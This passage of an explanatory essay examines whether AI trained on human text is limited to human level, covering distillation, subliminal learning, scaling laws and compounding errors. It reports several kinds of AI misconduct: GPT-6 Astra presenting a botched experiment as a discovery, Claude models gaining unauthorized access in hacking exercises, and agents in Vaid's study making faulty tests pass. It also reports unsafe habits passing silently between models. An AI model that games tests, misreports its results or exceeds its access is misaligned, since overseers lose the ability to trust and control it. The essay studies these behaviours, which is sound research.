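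The finding concerns sums that a model does without writing out the steps. If it writes out the carrying step by step before answering, later tokens can depend on those steps, and the model may then be partly using the schoolbook method. People also misdescribe how they think, so a wrong explanation doesn't by itself make a model less human. But it does mean that neither a model's answers nor its explanations of them can establish how it works.

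### Eleven tasks from one office

The research group Epoch AI gives models its own work to test how far they fall short of people. In the first full round, in October 2026, six models attempted 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The tasks included designing graphics, drafting short research reports, building interactive data tools, studying AI data centers and planning research. Each model got its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt without help.

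In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the two best-performing models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee. They may have met the easy requirements and missed the hard ones, so the percentage doesn't measure how close they were to replacing an employee. Epoch would have rejected every piece of this work or sent it back for revision if a person had submitted it.

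Newer models still fell short in November. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of six models reached the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65 percent on average, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of many benchmarks. Two Claude models, however, analyzed a data center as well as Epoch would expect a contractor to.

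Some of the failures came from poor judgment rather than missing knowledge. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented this as an important discovery about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a chart with too much information. In the November round, models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts, and preferred their own output to better work by people.

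One possible reason is that people rarely write down this kind of judgment. A published paper describes the experiment that worked, but rarely mentions that someone noticed a limit was set too low and threw out the earlier results. A model trained on papers has therefore seen far more finished experiments than examples of researchers catching such mistakes. This is a guess, and Epoch did not test it.

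Epoch observes that models do better when a task is clearly defined, as in coding and data analysis. Developers can also train models more easily on such tasks, because a computer can check the results. But a clear result isn't enough to make a model as good as the best people. In the card-based video game *Slay the Spire*, where it is easy to tell a win from a loss, Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra won 98 percent of its runs at the basic difficulty but only 17 percent at the hardest, where top human players win an estimated 85 percent.

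Language models are also weak at original research. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked models to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15 percent of the paper's improvement, after experiments that used thousands of dollars of computing. This was an early version of the test with only one technique to match, so the result could be very different for another technique.

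The office test is small too, and Epoch set and graded the tasks itself. A new hire with one attempt and nobody to ask might also miss some of the requirements. Models are also getting closer to meeting the standard for some tasks. Epoch dropped a basic chart-drawing task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

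### How a copy can beat its sources

Yudkowsky's argument about predicting the product of two primes shows that the task of imitating people doesn't limit a model to human ability, but it doesn't show how a model could do better than the people it learned from at what they were trying to do. One way is to average out their mistakes.

Suppose that in some chess position each player has a 60 percent chance of finding the best move. The other 40 percent is spread evenly over eight worse moves, at 5 percent each. A model that copies these players perfectly will also find the best move 60 percent of the time. But the software that picks from the model's probabilities has a setting called temperature, T, which changes each probability p_i to

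q_i = p_i^(1/T) / Σ p_j^(1/T).

At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same. Setting T = 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1, which raises the best move from 60 percent to 0.36/0.38, or about 95 percent. As T approaches zero, the model always plays the most popular move. It then plays better than anyone it learned from, because players make different mistakes and no single mistake is common.

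Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, showed this with networks that learned chess only from game records. Networks trained on games by players rated no higher than 1,000 or 1,300 reached ratings of about 1,500 at a low temperature. A network trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not clearly exceed that level, which the researchers attributed to less variety in its training data. They also proved that a low temperature can produce the effect under suitable conditions.

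Averaging many players' moves cancels out their mistakes only if the mistakes are reasonably independent. If 60 percent of players fall for the same trap, lowering the temperature to 0.5 can make the model fall for it 95 percent of the time. And if nobody in the data considers the best move, averaging can't select it. A model can also surpass any one of its sources by combining what they know. For example, no chemist has also read most of the world's case law. But this still draws on things that somebody wrote.

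The improved chess player is also a less faithful copy of people, because the spread of its moves no longer matches theirs. GPT-4.5's conversation wasn't typical either, which is why it was convincing.

### Rewarding results

Reinforcement learning moves further away from copying because it needs no human answer to copy. In a common form, the model makes several attempts at a problem, and a program or a person gives each one a score, R. The training software then raises or lowers the probability of each attempt in proportion to

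R − R̄,

where R̄ is the average score. If 2 of 16 attempts are correct and a correct answer scores 1, the average is 0.125. The two correct attempts get a push of +0.875 and the other fourteen a push of −0.125. A correct attempt gets the same push whether it used a method from a textbook or one that no person has ever tried.

How far a model trained on scores departs from people depends on where the scores come from. If people rate the answers, the model learns to produce what they like, so their judgment still limits it, although recognizing a good answer is often easier than writing one. If a computer checks a proof or runs a program, people only decide what to check.

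AlphaGo, a Go program by the AI company DeepMind, is the classic contrast. It beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016. DeepMind had first trained a network on about 30 million positions to predict the moves of strong human players, then improved it by having it play against itself. In the second game, AlphaGo estimated that a human would choose a particular move about one time in 10,000, but played it because its search suggested the move would help it win.

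AlphaGo Zero, which followed in 2017, used no human games. It began with the rules and random moves, and after three days of playing itself, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee. For comparison, DeepMind trained a network of the same design on human games. This network predicted human moves better, but it lost to AlphaGo Zero.

Sutton's view that systems built on human knowledge eventually lose to systems that learn for themselves fits this history well, but it is harder to apply to language. A Go program that starts with no knowledge gets some feedback from its first game, because even random play produces a winner. But a language model that picks tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 has a 1 in 10^100 chance of producing one particular 20-token answer to a problem. If every attempt fails, every score equals the average and the model has nothing to learn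 from. A model pretrained to copy human writing might solve the same problem once in a hundred tries, which is often enough for it to start learning from its own results.

### A proof that nobody had written

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results by AI, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Subhash Khot had proposed the conjecture in 2002. It concerns puzzles with many variables and many rules, where each rule links two variables, so that choosing a value for one leaves exactly one allowed value for the other. The conjecture holds that it is NP-hard to tell puzzles in which almost all the rules can hold at once from puzzles in which almost none can. (If a problem is NP-hard, a fast method for it would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, which most experts think is impossible.)

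The result implies that for many optimization problems, it is NP-hard to find even slightly better approximations than the standard ones, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse*. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had been working toward a proof for as long as he had known her. She found that the AI's proof used a completely new construction, but that much of it was unclear and it name-dropped earlier work. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists who had heard rumors of an AI proof rushed to publish a milestone result of their own.

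The proof comes with a version for Lean, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument. Lean can therefore confirm a proof that no person has understood, as long as someone checks that the statement in Lean matches the intended conjecture. The day after the release, Aaronson wrote that humans had apparently understood almost none of the new proofs so far.

This shouldn't be credited to pretraining alone. No mathematician had found a proof, so the system couldn't have repeated one from its training text or reached one by taking a vote among mathematicians, as the chess networks did among players. A pretrained network might still have assembled a proof from known ideas, but no leading model now relies on pretraining alone. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announces a model that OpenAI says had already helped to solve long-open problems in mathematics, and attributes the model to years of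 work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together.

To tell how much pretraining and post-training each contributed, researchers would have to give the same problem to the network as it was before post-training, with the same amount of computing and the same chance to check its work, and see how far it got. Crediting the proof entirely to rewards would be just as hard to defend as crediting it entirely to pretraining. The proof builds on decades of research that the model could know about only because people had written it down.

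### Did believers in a human ceiling forecast badly?

Forecasts of AI progress were generally too low, as one would expect if many people assumed that systems trained on human text would stop near human level. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of progress. The public and superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less, and only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, by a little.

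Todd acknowledges that some of his own forecasts were too low. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. He had not expected 97 percent until 2030. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he predicted 23 percent by the end of 2026, but models reached 53 percent a year before then.

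The largest forecasting error concerned problems that no human had solved, so it is the most relevant to whether AI ability has a ceiling. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve an open problem as major as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. These are seven famous questions, each with a million-dollar prize. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of them in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. He had put the chance of such a solution by the end of 2027 at 7 percent, partly because he thought there might be a large gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new insights.

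That last reason comes close to a belief in a ceiling, but Todd doesn't sort forecasters by whether they believed in one, so his scores can't show that those who did were worse. People had many other reasons to guess low. Todd mostly blames two errors unrelated to human level. He didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he forecast a rate between it and the older, slower trend. He also underestimated how quickly a benchmark score climbs once it rises above the lowest levels, where going from 2 to 4 percent represents as much progress as going from 10 to 20.

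Forecasters did not always underestimate AI progress. Epoch AI found that the median forecasts for 2025 were mostly close to the results. For FrontierMath, the median forecast was 40 percent and the actual score was 40.7 percent. The clear exception was a cybersecurity benchmark, on which models scored 82 percent instead of the predicted 62. Todd and most other forecasters also correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment.

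Todd's record is strong evidence against the view that a system that starts by copying people will stay at their level whatever developers do to it afterward. But someone could have expected copying alone to stop near human level and reinforcement learning to carry models past it. The record isn't evidence against that view, because the systems that beat the forecasts had been trained in both ways. A proper test would ask people in advance whether they expected a ceiling, and for which kind of training.

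## Can one language model be copied from another's answers?

Training one language model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher) is called distillation. Researchers can measure how much of the teacher's ability the student picks up. They can ask the teacher new questions, give both models the same test, and train several students from one starting point to see what each kind of data adds. They can't do this with the millions of people whose text goes into pretraining.

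The copier first chooses prompts that cover the abilities they want, such as programming questions. They collect the teacher's answers, with its written reasoning if they can get it, and discard the bad answers. They then continue training an existing model, the student, on the rest, using the same loss as in pretraining. The student is usually pretrained, so its final ability comes partly from the teacher and partly from its earlier training.

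Answers contain much less information than the probabilities behind them. If the teacher gives "fridge" a probability of 70 percent and "refrigerator" 30 percent, each answer contains only one of the words. After 100 answers, a copier's estimate of the 70 percent would typically be off by about 5 percentage points. The probabilities would give the exact figure, along with figures for tens of thousands of other tokens, most of which would never appear in the sample. A company that distills its own model has these probabilities. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) points out that someone copying a competitor's model usually doesn't, because the competitor shows customers only the text.

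*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) describes a method in which the student writes some text and the teacher supplies its own probabilities for the next token at every point. The loss is the divergence between the two models' probabilities, so the copier can tell how far apart the models still are. A loss on human text doesn't provide this information.

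### Students that sounded like ChatGPT

In early 2023 several groups trained small models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the copies were nearly as good. The developers of one, Vicuna, claimed it had 90 percent of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande and colleagues tested such claims by training models with up to 13 billion adjustable numbers on roughly 90,000 of ChatGPT's conversations and answers, most of which users had posted online.

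The student models looked impressive at first. About 70 crowd workers compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which model had written each answer. They rated about 70 percent of the student models' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better.

On factual questions with known answers, however, the largest model's score fell from 20 to 15 after it was trained on ChatGPT's answers, while ChatGPT scored 31. The models trained this way didn't improve at programming or general knowledge either.

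The models trained on ChatGPT's answers had learned its style. Before training, a model wrote a list in 13 percent of the cases where ChatGPT did, and after training on 150 million tokens it did so in 81 percent. When the researchers asked ChatGPT the same questions again, it repeated its use of a list in 83 percent of those cases, so on this measure the trained model was almost as close to ChatGPT as ChatGPT was to itself. When asked how one machine-learning method improves on another, the trained model gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, just as ChatGPT had. But its explanation was completely wrong, and a crowd worker without technical training could easily miss the error.

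Gudibande and colleagues argue that ChatGPT learned far more in pretraining than a student could learn from about a thousandth as much data. Copying a single skill worked much better. The largest model, trained on 6,000 questions and answers that ChatGPT wrote in the style of the factual test, scored 27 and closed nearly two thirds of the gap. Starting with a larger model helped more than collecting more answers. These results are evidence against being able to copy all of ChatGPT into a much weaker model, but they don't rule out copying a narrower ability into a better one.

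### Copying the reasoning

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company then used R1 to write 800,000 training examples for smaller Qwen and Llama models. It didn't train these smaller models with reinforcement learning. For comparison, DeepSeek trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters using reinforcement learning instead of R1's examples, for more than 10,000 steps.

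| Model | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-billion Qwen with reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| 32-billion Qwen trained on R1's examples | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |

On every test, the student trained on R1's examples beat the one trained with rewards. It also came close to R1 in mathematics, though R1 is about twenty times its size. Even a student with 1.5 billion parameters solved 28.9 percent of the AIME problems, while OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 9.3 percent.

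These students did much better than the 2023 students partly because R1's examples included the intermediate steps, which make hard problems easier to learn. They also started from better models, and DeepSeek tested them on the kinds of problems that R1 was good at. None of the three tests in the table measures memory for ordinary facts, which was a weakness of the earlier students.

The comparison may make distillation look better than it is, because someone else might get more out of reinforcement learning and the cost of the student doesn't include the cost of making R1. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is economical but that going beyond human intelligence may still require more powerful base models and more reinforcement learning.

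### The accusations of 2026

If written reasoning is such good training data, competitors have a reason to collect it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting it from Claude. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

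According to Anthropic, DeepSeek prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. These steps may not match how Claude reached the answer, since Claude has also given a wrong account of how it adds 36 and 59. But a student model can still learn from the steps if they are good. DeepSeek also allegedly had Claude grade answers, which would let a copier train a model with Claude's grades as a reward instead of having it imitate Claude's text.

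In September, three US agencies broadened the accusation to include Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. Their joint advisory (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) called distillation the core of the six companies' AI development. On September 30, OpenAI blamed people associated with Moonshot for part of another campaign, though Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that the company offered no hard evidence.

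China's Ministry of Commerce called the agencies' allegations groundless. It argued that distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. Anthropic agrees that the technique is widespread and legitimate, but objects to competitors using false accounts to get around its terms and regional restrictions.

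DeepSeek says in its paper that it pretrained V3, the model behind R1, on ordinary web pages and e-books, and didn't deliberately add text by OpenAI's models in the final phase of pretraining. But some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly. This account covers only pretraining, so it doesn't answer the accusation that DeepSeek collected Claude's answers for later stages of training.

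The accusers' evidence is hard to judge from outside. Anthropic says it traced accounts to particular researchers through technical records and saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. These claims are fairly specific, but Anthropic competes with these companies and has long supported restrictions on selling them chips. The agencies' advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, which is puzzling because those two models came out months after R1 and could have helped only with later versions.

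### Do copiers catch up?

Even if all the accusations are true, they don't show how much of the Chinese models' ability came from distillation. Anthropic says the models' advances depend on distillation "in significant part", and the agencies make a stronger claim. When US officials made similar claims about Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July, researchers objected that evidence was lacking, and some pointed to the model's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

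If each of the 16 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens, which is only a guess, the copied text would total 32 billion tokens. DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion, over 400 times as many. So the copied answers could not have replaced pretraining, which takes a great deal of computing power. But they could still have mattered, because R1's students show that a fairly small number of good examples can make a large difference to a model that is already pretrained.

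DeepSeek's results give some idea of what a company can do without a teacher model. Before making R1, it trained R1-Zero directly from the pretrained V3, using rewards but no examples of good reasoning. R1-Zero solved 77.9 percent of the AIME problems, almost as many as R1. If DeepSeek's account is accurate, most of R1's mathematical ability came from V3's pretraining and from reinforcement learning. The smaller Qwen student needed R1's examples to get close to that score. The share of a model's ability that comes from distillation can therefore vary widely, even within one company.

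To measure how much the copied answers contributed to Kimi K3, someone would have to train the same pretrained model with and without them, using equal computing power. An outsider can't do this without Moonshot's data.

A company that only copied would always be behind, because the model it copies has to exist first. The delay could be much shorter than the seven or more years by which Soviet copies of IBM's computers trailed the West, since training on a new model's answers doesn't require rebuilding a factory. A copier can also learn from several models and then use reinforcement learning to surpass them all. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in September that GLM-5.3, a model from Z.ai, rivaled its own Claude Mythos at hacking. This suggests that a follower can catch up with a leading model in at least one important skill,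 though it doesn't show that copying was the reason.

A model can learn another's skills without learning to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic warns that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop Claude from helping with, say, biological weapons. The student models in the 2023 study did learn from ChatGPT to refuse questionable requests, but their training data came from ordinary users, some of whom had presumably asked for things ChatGPT wouldn't provide. Training data collected by asking only programming questions will contain few refusals.

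### A preference hidden in numbers

A student model can also pick up a trait that isn't visible in the answers. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model with a preference for owls could pass it on to another model through lists of numbers. They called the effect subliminal learning.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with several animals. For example, they told a Qwen model that it loved wolves and thought about them all the time, then asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded replies containing anything except numbers and separators, and kept 10,000 examples. They trained a fresh copy of the same Qwen model on these numbers, without the instruction about wolves, then asked it 50 questions, such as what its favorite animal was, 100 times each. The original model mentioned wolves in 8.9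 percent of its answers, and the trained copy in up to 50.4 percent.

Cloud and colleagues explained this by the fact that the teacher and student start with the same weights, the adjustable numbers in the network. Suppose further training changes the teacher's weights by a small amount d, which makes it love owls. This also changes its outputs on number prompts by about Jd, where J describes how strongly each output depends on each weight. If the student then takes a small training step toward the teacher's outputs, its weights change by roughly

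s = ηJᵀJd,

where η sets the size of the step. To see whether the two changes point the same way, we can take their dot product:

s · d = η|Jd|².

This is never negative, and it is positive whenever d affects the numbers. So the student's weights move partly in the direction that gave the teacher its preference for owls, even though the student was trained on numbers. A student that started with different weights would have a different J, so the same numbers could move its weights in an unrelated direction.

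That argument applies to a teacher whose weights have changed, but Nief and colleagues only gave their teacher an instruction. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that such an instruction works much like adding a fixed set of values, called a steering vector, to the activity inside the network. For instance, a vector that makes the model talk about cats also slightly changes which numbers it picks. A student can predict those numbers better by learning a similar vector, which also gives it the preference for cats. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it was writing, almost none of the preference transferred.

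The effect is fragile. The wolf student's 50.4 percent fell to 12.9 percent when Nief and colleagues left out the standard opening instruction it had seen in training. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found that the usual method produced meaningful transfer in only one of four models. The effect also disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all of the student's weights instead of a small add-on, so they called it an artifact of the add-on. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that the effect is typically absent when all the weights can change freely, but that penalizing large changes can bring it out. However, Tang and colleagues produced the effect in a small model while training all the weights, so the add-on can't be the whole explanation.

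They also tested whether the two models have to start out the same. When the models did, 97 percent of the students ended up with a stronger preference than any student in a comparison group, typically by 35.3 percentage points. When the models had different starting weights and were pretrained on the data in a different order, only 19 percent did, typically by 0.8 points. The effect can therefore occur without a shared starting point, but it is usually tiny.

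### Finding what nobody meant to copy

A company that trains its new model on answers from an older one with the same base probably has a higher risk of passing on the older model's preferences than a company copying a competitor's model. But copying a competitor's model still carries some risk. Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between different model families through ordinary text that researchers had filtered.

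A copied model can inherit habits more harmful than a fondness for wolves. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports that an agent inherited its teacher's unsafe habit from records of safe behavior, even after the researchers had removed telltale keywords. In one version, the habit was to try a command that changes file permissions before trying anything else. Neither checking the training data nor testing the skills the copier wanted would reveal such a habit. By contrast, when NEC copied two useless transistors from Intel's chip, an engineer could see them in the layout.

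The teacher model's owner could also make copies worse on purpose. The US agencies recommend that AI companies do this by subtly altering their answers to suspected copiers, much as Zilog's designers built traps into the Z80. The agencies add that Chinese companies already check the answers they collect for such changes.

Copiers may be able to find some hidden traits. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) presents a method that identified a trait a student had picked up, without the researchers specifying the trait in advance. The researchers tested the method on only one model, and it assumes that the teacher shows the trait consistently across tasks. It might miss a habit that appears only after a particular trigger.

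## How well can a copy's behavior be predicted in new conditions?

Someone who has copied a system may want to predict its average performance, its response to a particular input, or its behavior in conditions nobody has tested. Being able to predict one doesn't guarantee being able to predict the others. An insurer can forecast how many drivers will crash next year without knowing whether a given driver will crash tomorrow, or how people who have driven only in summer would cope with ice.

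A software copy's response to a particular input is easier to predict because a tester can run the copy on that input in advance. If the answers vary, the tester can reset the copy and run it many times. But the tester has to know the input beforehand, and an agent's inputs depend on its earlier actions and on how other people and programs respond to them.

### Predicting the average

Developers can predict a language model's average loss remarkably well. As they use more computing power to train larger networks on more text, the loss falls along a smooth curve, roughly

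L(C) = L∞ + aC^(−b),

where C is the amount of computing and L∞, a and b are constants. Researchers call such formulas scaling laws. Developers find the constants by fitting the curve to small training runs, then extend it to a large one. L∞ is the loss that would remain however much computing they used, so it serves as an estimate of the text's entropy. If b is 0.05, ten times as much computing reduces the rest of the loss by about 11 percent. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss on a collection of code from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth as much computing.

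A developer can forecast a network's loss without knowing how the network makes its predictions. But the forecast doesn't show what the network will be able to do, partly because the loss is an average over all tokens. Suppose a new skill affects one token in 10,000 and raises the probability of the right token from one in eight to nearly one. The model saves about 3 bits on each of those tokens, but its average loss falls by only about 0.0003 bits per token.

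Abilities can also improve suddenly while the loss falls smoothly. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 80 percent of the time completes the task about 1 percent of the time. At 90 percent per step it succeeds 12 percent of the time, at 95 percent 36 percent, and at 99 percent 82 percent. This helps explain why benchmark scores often climb quickly once they rise above the lowest levels, which Todd didn't anticipate. A forecaster who knew the success rate for each step could have predicted the climb, but the loss on general text doesn't provide that rate, and post-training changes the model's abilities again.

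### What a clean test record proves

If a system fails on a fraction p of inputs, the chance that it passes n independent random tests is (1 − p)^n. This chance drops to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. So a tester who sees no failures in 3,000 random tests can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 0.1 percent. But an assistant that handles a million requests a day could still fail almost a thousand times daily.

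The rule holds only for inputs drawn the same way as the tests. Bun's test suite was written by hand and was not a random sample of what users do, so the rule can't be used to infer a failure rate below about two in a million from its 1,386,826 checks. Sumner also kept changing the code until it passed, so the final pass was weaker evidence than passing new tests on the first attempt would have been. AI developers have the same problem when they use a benchmark to guide training and then report the score.

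Even a random sample can become misleading when conditions change. The overall failure rate is an average over conditions,

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …,

where each w is how common a condition is and each p is how often the system fails in it. Suppose a system fails half the time in a condition that makes up one in 100,000 of its inputs. A tester who runs 3,000 random tests has only a 3 percent chance of meeting that condition at all. If it later makes up a tenth of the inputs, the system will fail 5 percent of the time, although nothing inside it has changed.

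Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search through roughly 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other sources. It found four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, or about one per 120 million transcripts. But all four happened in hacking exercises built by the same partner, which had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access and had connected it to the internet by mistake. The average is therefore almost no help in predicting how often Claude would do this under those conditions, and a tester who had not thought of them could not have measured it. Near faced much the same problem and could not rule out faults in features that no Super Nintendo game used.

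### Small mistakes on long tasks

An agent's early mistakes can also create conditions that nobody tested. Behavioral cloning trains a network to repeat a demonstrator's actions in the same situations. If a car steered by such a network drifts toward the edge of the road, the network has to respond to a view that is rare in its training data, because a careful driver rarely drifts there. It is then more likely to make another mistake, which takes the car even further from the situations in that data.

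Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Suppose the network makes a mistake with probability ε at each step in situations the demonstrator visited, and the task has T steps, each of which can cost at most 1. The extra cost, compared with the demonstrator, can be as high as

T²ε.

If a network makes mistakes at an average rate of ε per step, its chance of making at least one in a task of T steps is at most Tε. A single mistake can spoil up to T steps, so the expected number of spoiled steps is at most T²ε. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the network has about a 10 percent chance of making a mistake, and the bound is 10 spoiled steps. If the first mistake spoils every remaining step, the expected number is about 5, because on average the mistake comes about halfway through the task. But some tasks reach the full bound, and doubling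 the length of the task quadruples it.

A remedy is to train the network on the consequences of its own mistakes. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, let the network act, asked the demonstrator what to do in each situation it reached, added those answers to the training data, and trained it again. They repeated this several times and improved on earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game and playing *Super Mario Bros.* The extra cost is then of the order of

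uTε,

where u is the most that one wrong action can cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterward. If a wrong action costs only 1 because the demonstrator can recover at once, the example gives 0.1 instead of 10. If the car has gone over a cliff, the demonstrator can't help, and u may be as large as T. The comparison also assumes that the network can achieve the same error rate in the situations it gets itself into, which may be harder than achieving it on a careful driver's route.

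Researchers have since disagreed about when the larger penalty is unavoidable. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) shows that for some tasks no method can keep the penalty from growing with the square of the task's length, even if the learner can question the demonstrator. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), Foster, Block and Misra assume that the learner applies one rule throughout the task, so that what it learns at one step helps at the others. If the demonstrator also always does the same thing in the same situation, training with the logarithmic loss used for language models makes the penalty grow only in proportion to the task's length.

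The second assumption fails for human text because people don't always continue a sentence the same way. For demonstrators who vary, Foster and colleagues prove that the copy's shortfall in performance can still grow with the square of the length, unless conditions such as easy recovery from mistakes hold. They also assume that the network can match the demonstrator exactly. In their small text-generation experiments, the length of the text made little difference to the copy's performance, though the results were less clear than for a simulated walker and a video game.

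### Do current models suffer from compounding errors?

A pretrained model has to continue from whatever it has just written, including mistakes, as when the chess commentary lost track of a queen still on the board. Agents built from such models can similarly get stuck repeating their earlier errors. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) examined agents' failures on three benchmarks and estimated that between 20 and 48 percent involved something like this, though deciding which steps were wrong was partly subjective. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) explains how an error can spread unnoticed. If an agent fails to filter a table early on, it may base all its later work on the wrong table and produce a report that is consistent but false.

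Even so, T²ε would be a poor forecast for today's agents, because developers no longer train them only by imitation. In reinforcement learning, a model works from situations its own actions have created, including bad ones. It can learn to recover from these even though it receives a score instead of a demonstrator's correction.

Models' ability to correct themselves without outside help is less certain. In a comparison described in *The Horizon Gap* (2026), GPT-3.5 answered 66 percent of questions correctly and fixed 26.8 percent of its errors. The strongest model answered 94 percent correctly but fixed only 16.7 percent of its errors, possibly because they were on harder questions. It still ended up with far fewer wrong answers. *The Horizon Gap* argues that success on long tasks depends increasingly on the software around the model, which can catch failures before they spread. The Bun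 port fits this argument, since Claude had a compiler, reviewing sessions and tests to expose its mistakes.

The problem affects robots more directly because they often still learn by behavioral cloning. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) examines a common response, which is to have the robot carry out several actions each time it runs the network. This leaves fewer decisions that can go wrong, but the robot reacts more slowly to surprises.

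### Copying the wrong reason

A learner can also match a demonstrator almost perfectly for the wrong reason. Suppose a network learns to drive from video that shows the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Braking lasts for several frames, so the network can usually predict braking from the light and ignore pedestrians in the road. The network would score well on new recordings too. But when the network drives, the light won't come on until it brakes, so it may never start braking.

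Researchers call this causal confusion. The learner responds to something that accompanies the demonstrator's reason for acting, instead of the reason itself. Companies face an equivalent problem, called causal ambiguity, when they copy a rival. More recordings of the same kind don't help, because the light and the braking occur together in all of them. The trainer has to separate the two, for example by covering the dashboard or by letting the network drive and correcting it.

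Researchers can't easily tell how common this is in language models, because text contains many possible clues and they rarely know which ones a model uses. Rewards can cause a similar confusion. Correct code usually passes its tests, so a model rewarded for passing tests might learn to write correct code or just to get past the tests. Ordinary programming tasks won't show which it learned, but a task with a faulty test can.

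### Agents that cheated after seeing a cheat

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions prohibited code written specially for the test inputs and told agents to stop and explain if a task was impossible. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for instance by returning the wrong answer for that one input. Vaid recorded the design and predictions of all 17 experiments in advance. About 80 percent of the 20,111 agents ran on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

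Only 7 percent of the agents cheated when working alone. In another experiment, agents worked in teams and could open a file showing their teammates' previous code, which software had labeled as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. Testing agents working alone would not have predicted this, even though the model and the rule against cheating were the same.

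A small change in the instructions had a large effect. With no teammate's work in view, 4 of 68 agents cheated. When the instructions included a sentence explaining that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated.

Vaid offers two explanations for the copying. Agents may have taken the label as permission, or they may have learned from the cheat how to pass a test that they couldn't pass honestly. Both probably played a part. When agents were told in an added line that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96 to 68 percent, so the label mattered. But 68 percent is still high for a cheat that had been exposed. When an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated anyway. A warning from an honest agent worked much better before the system accepted the cheat than after, when 82 percent of agents cheated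 despite the warning.

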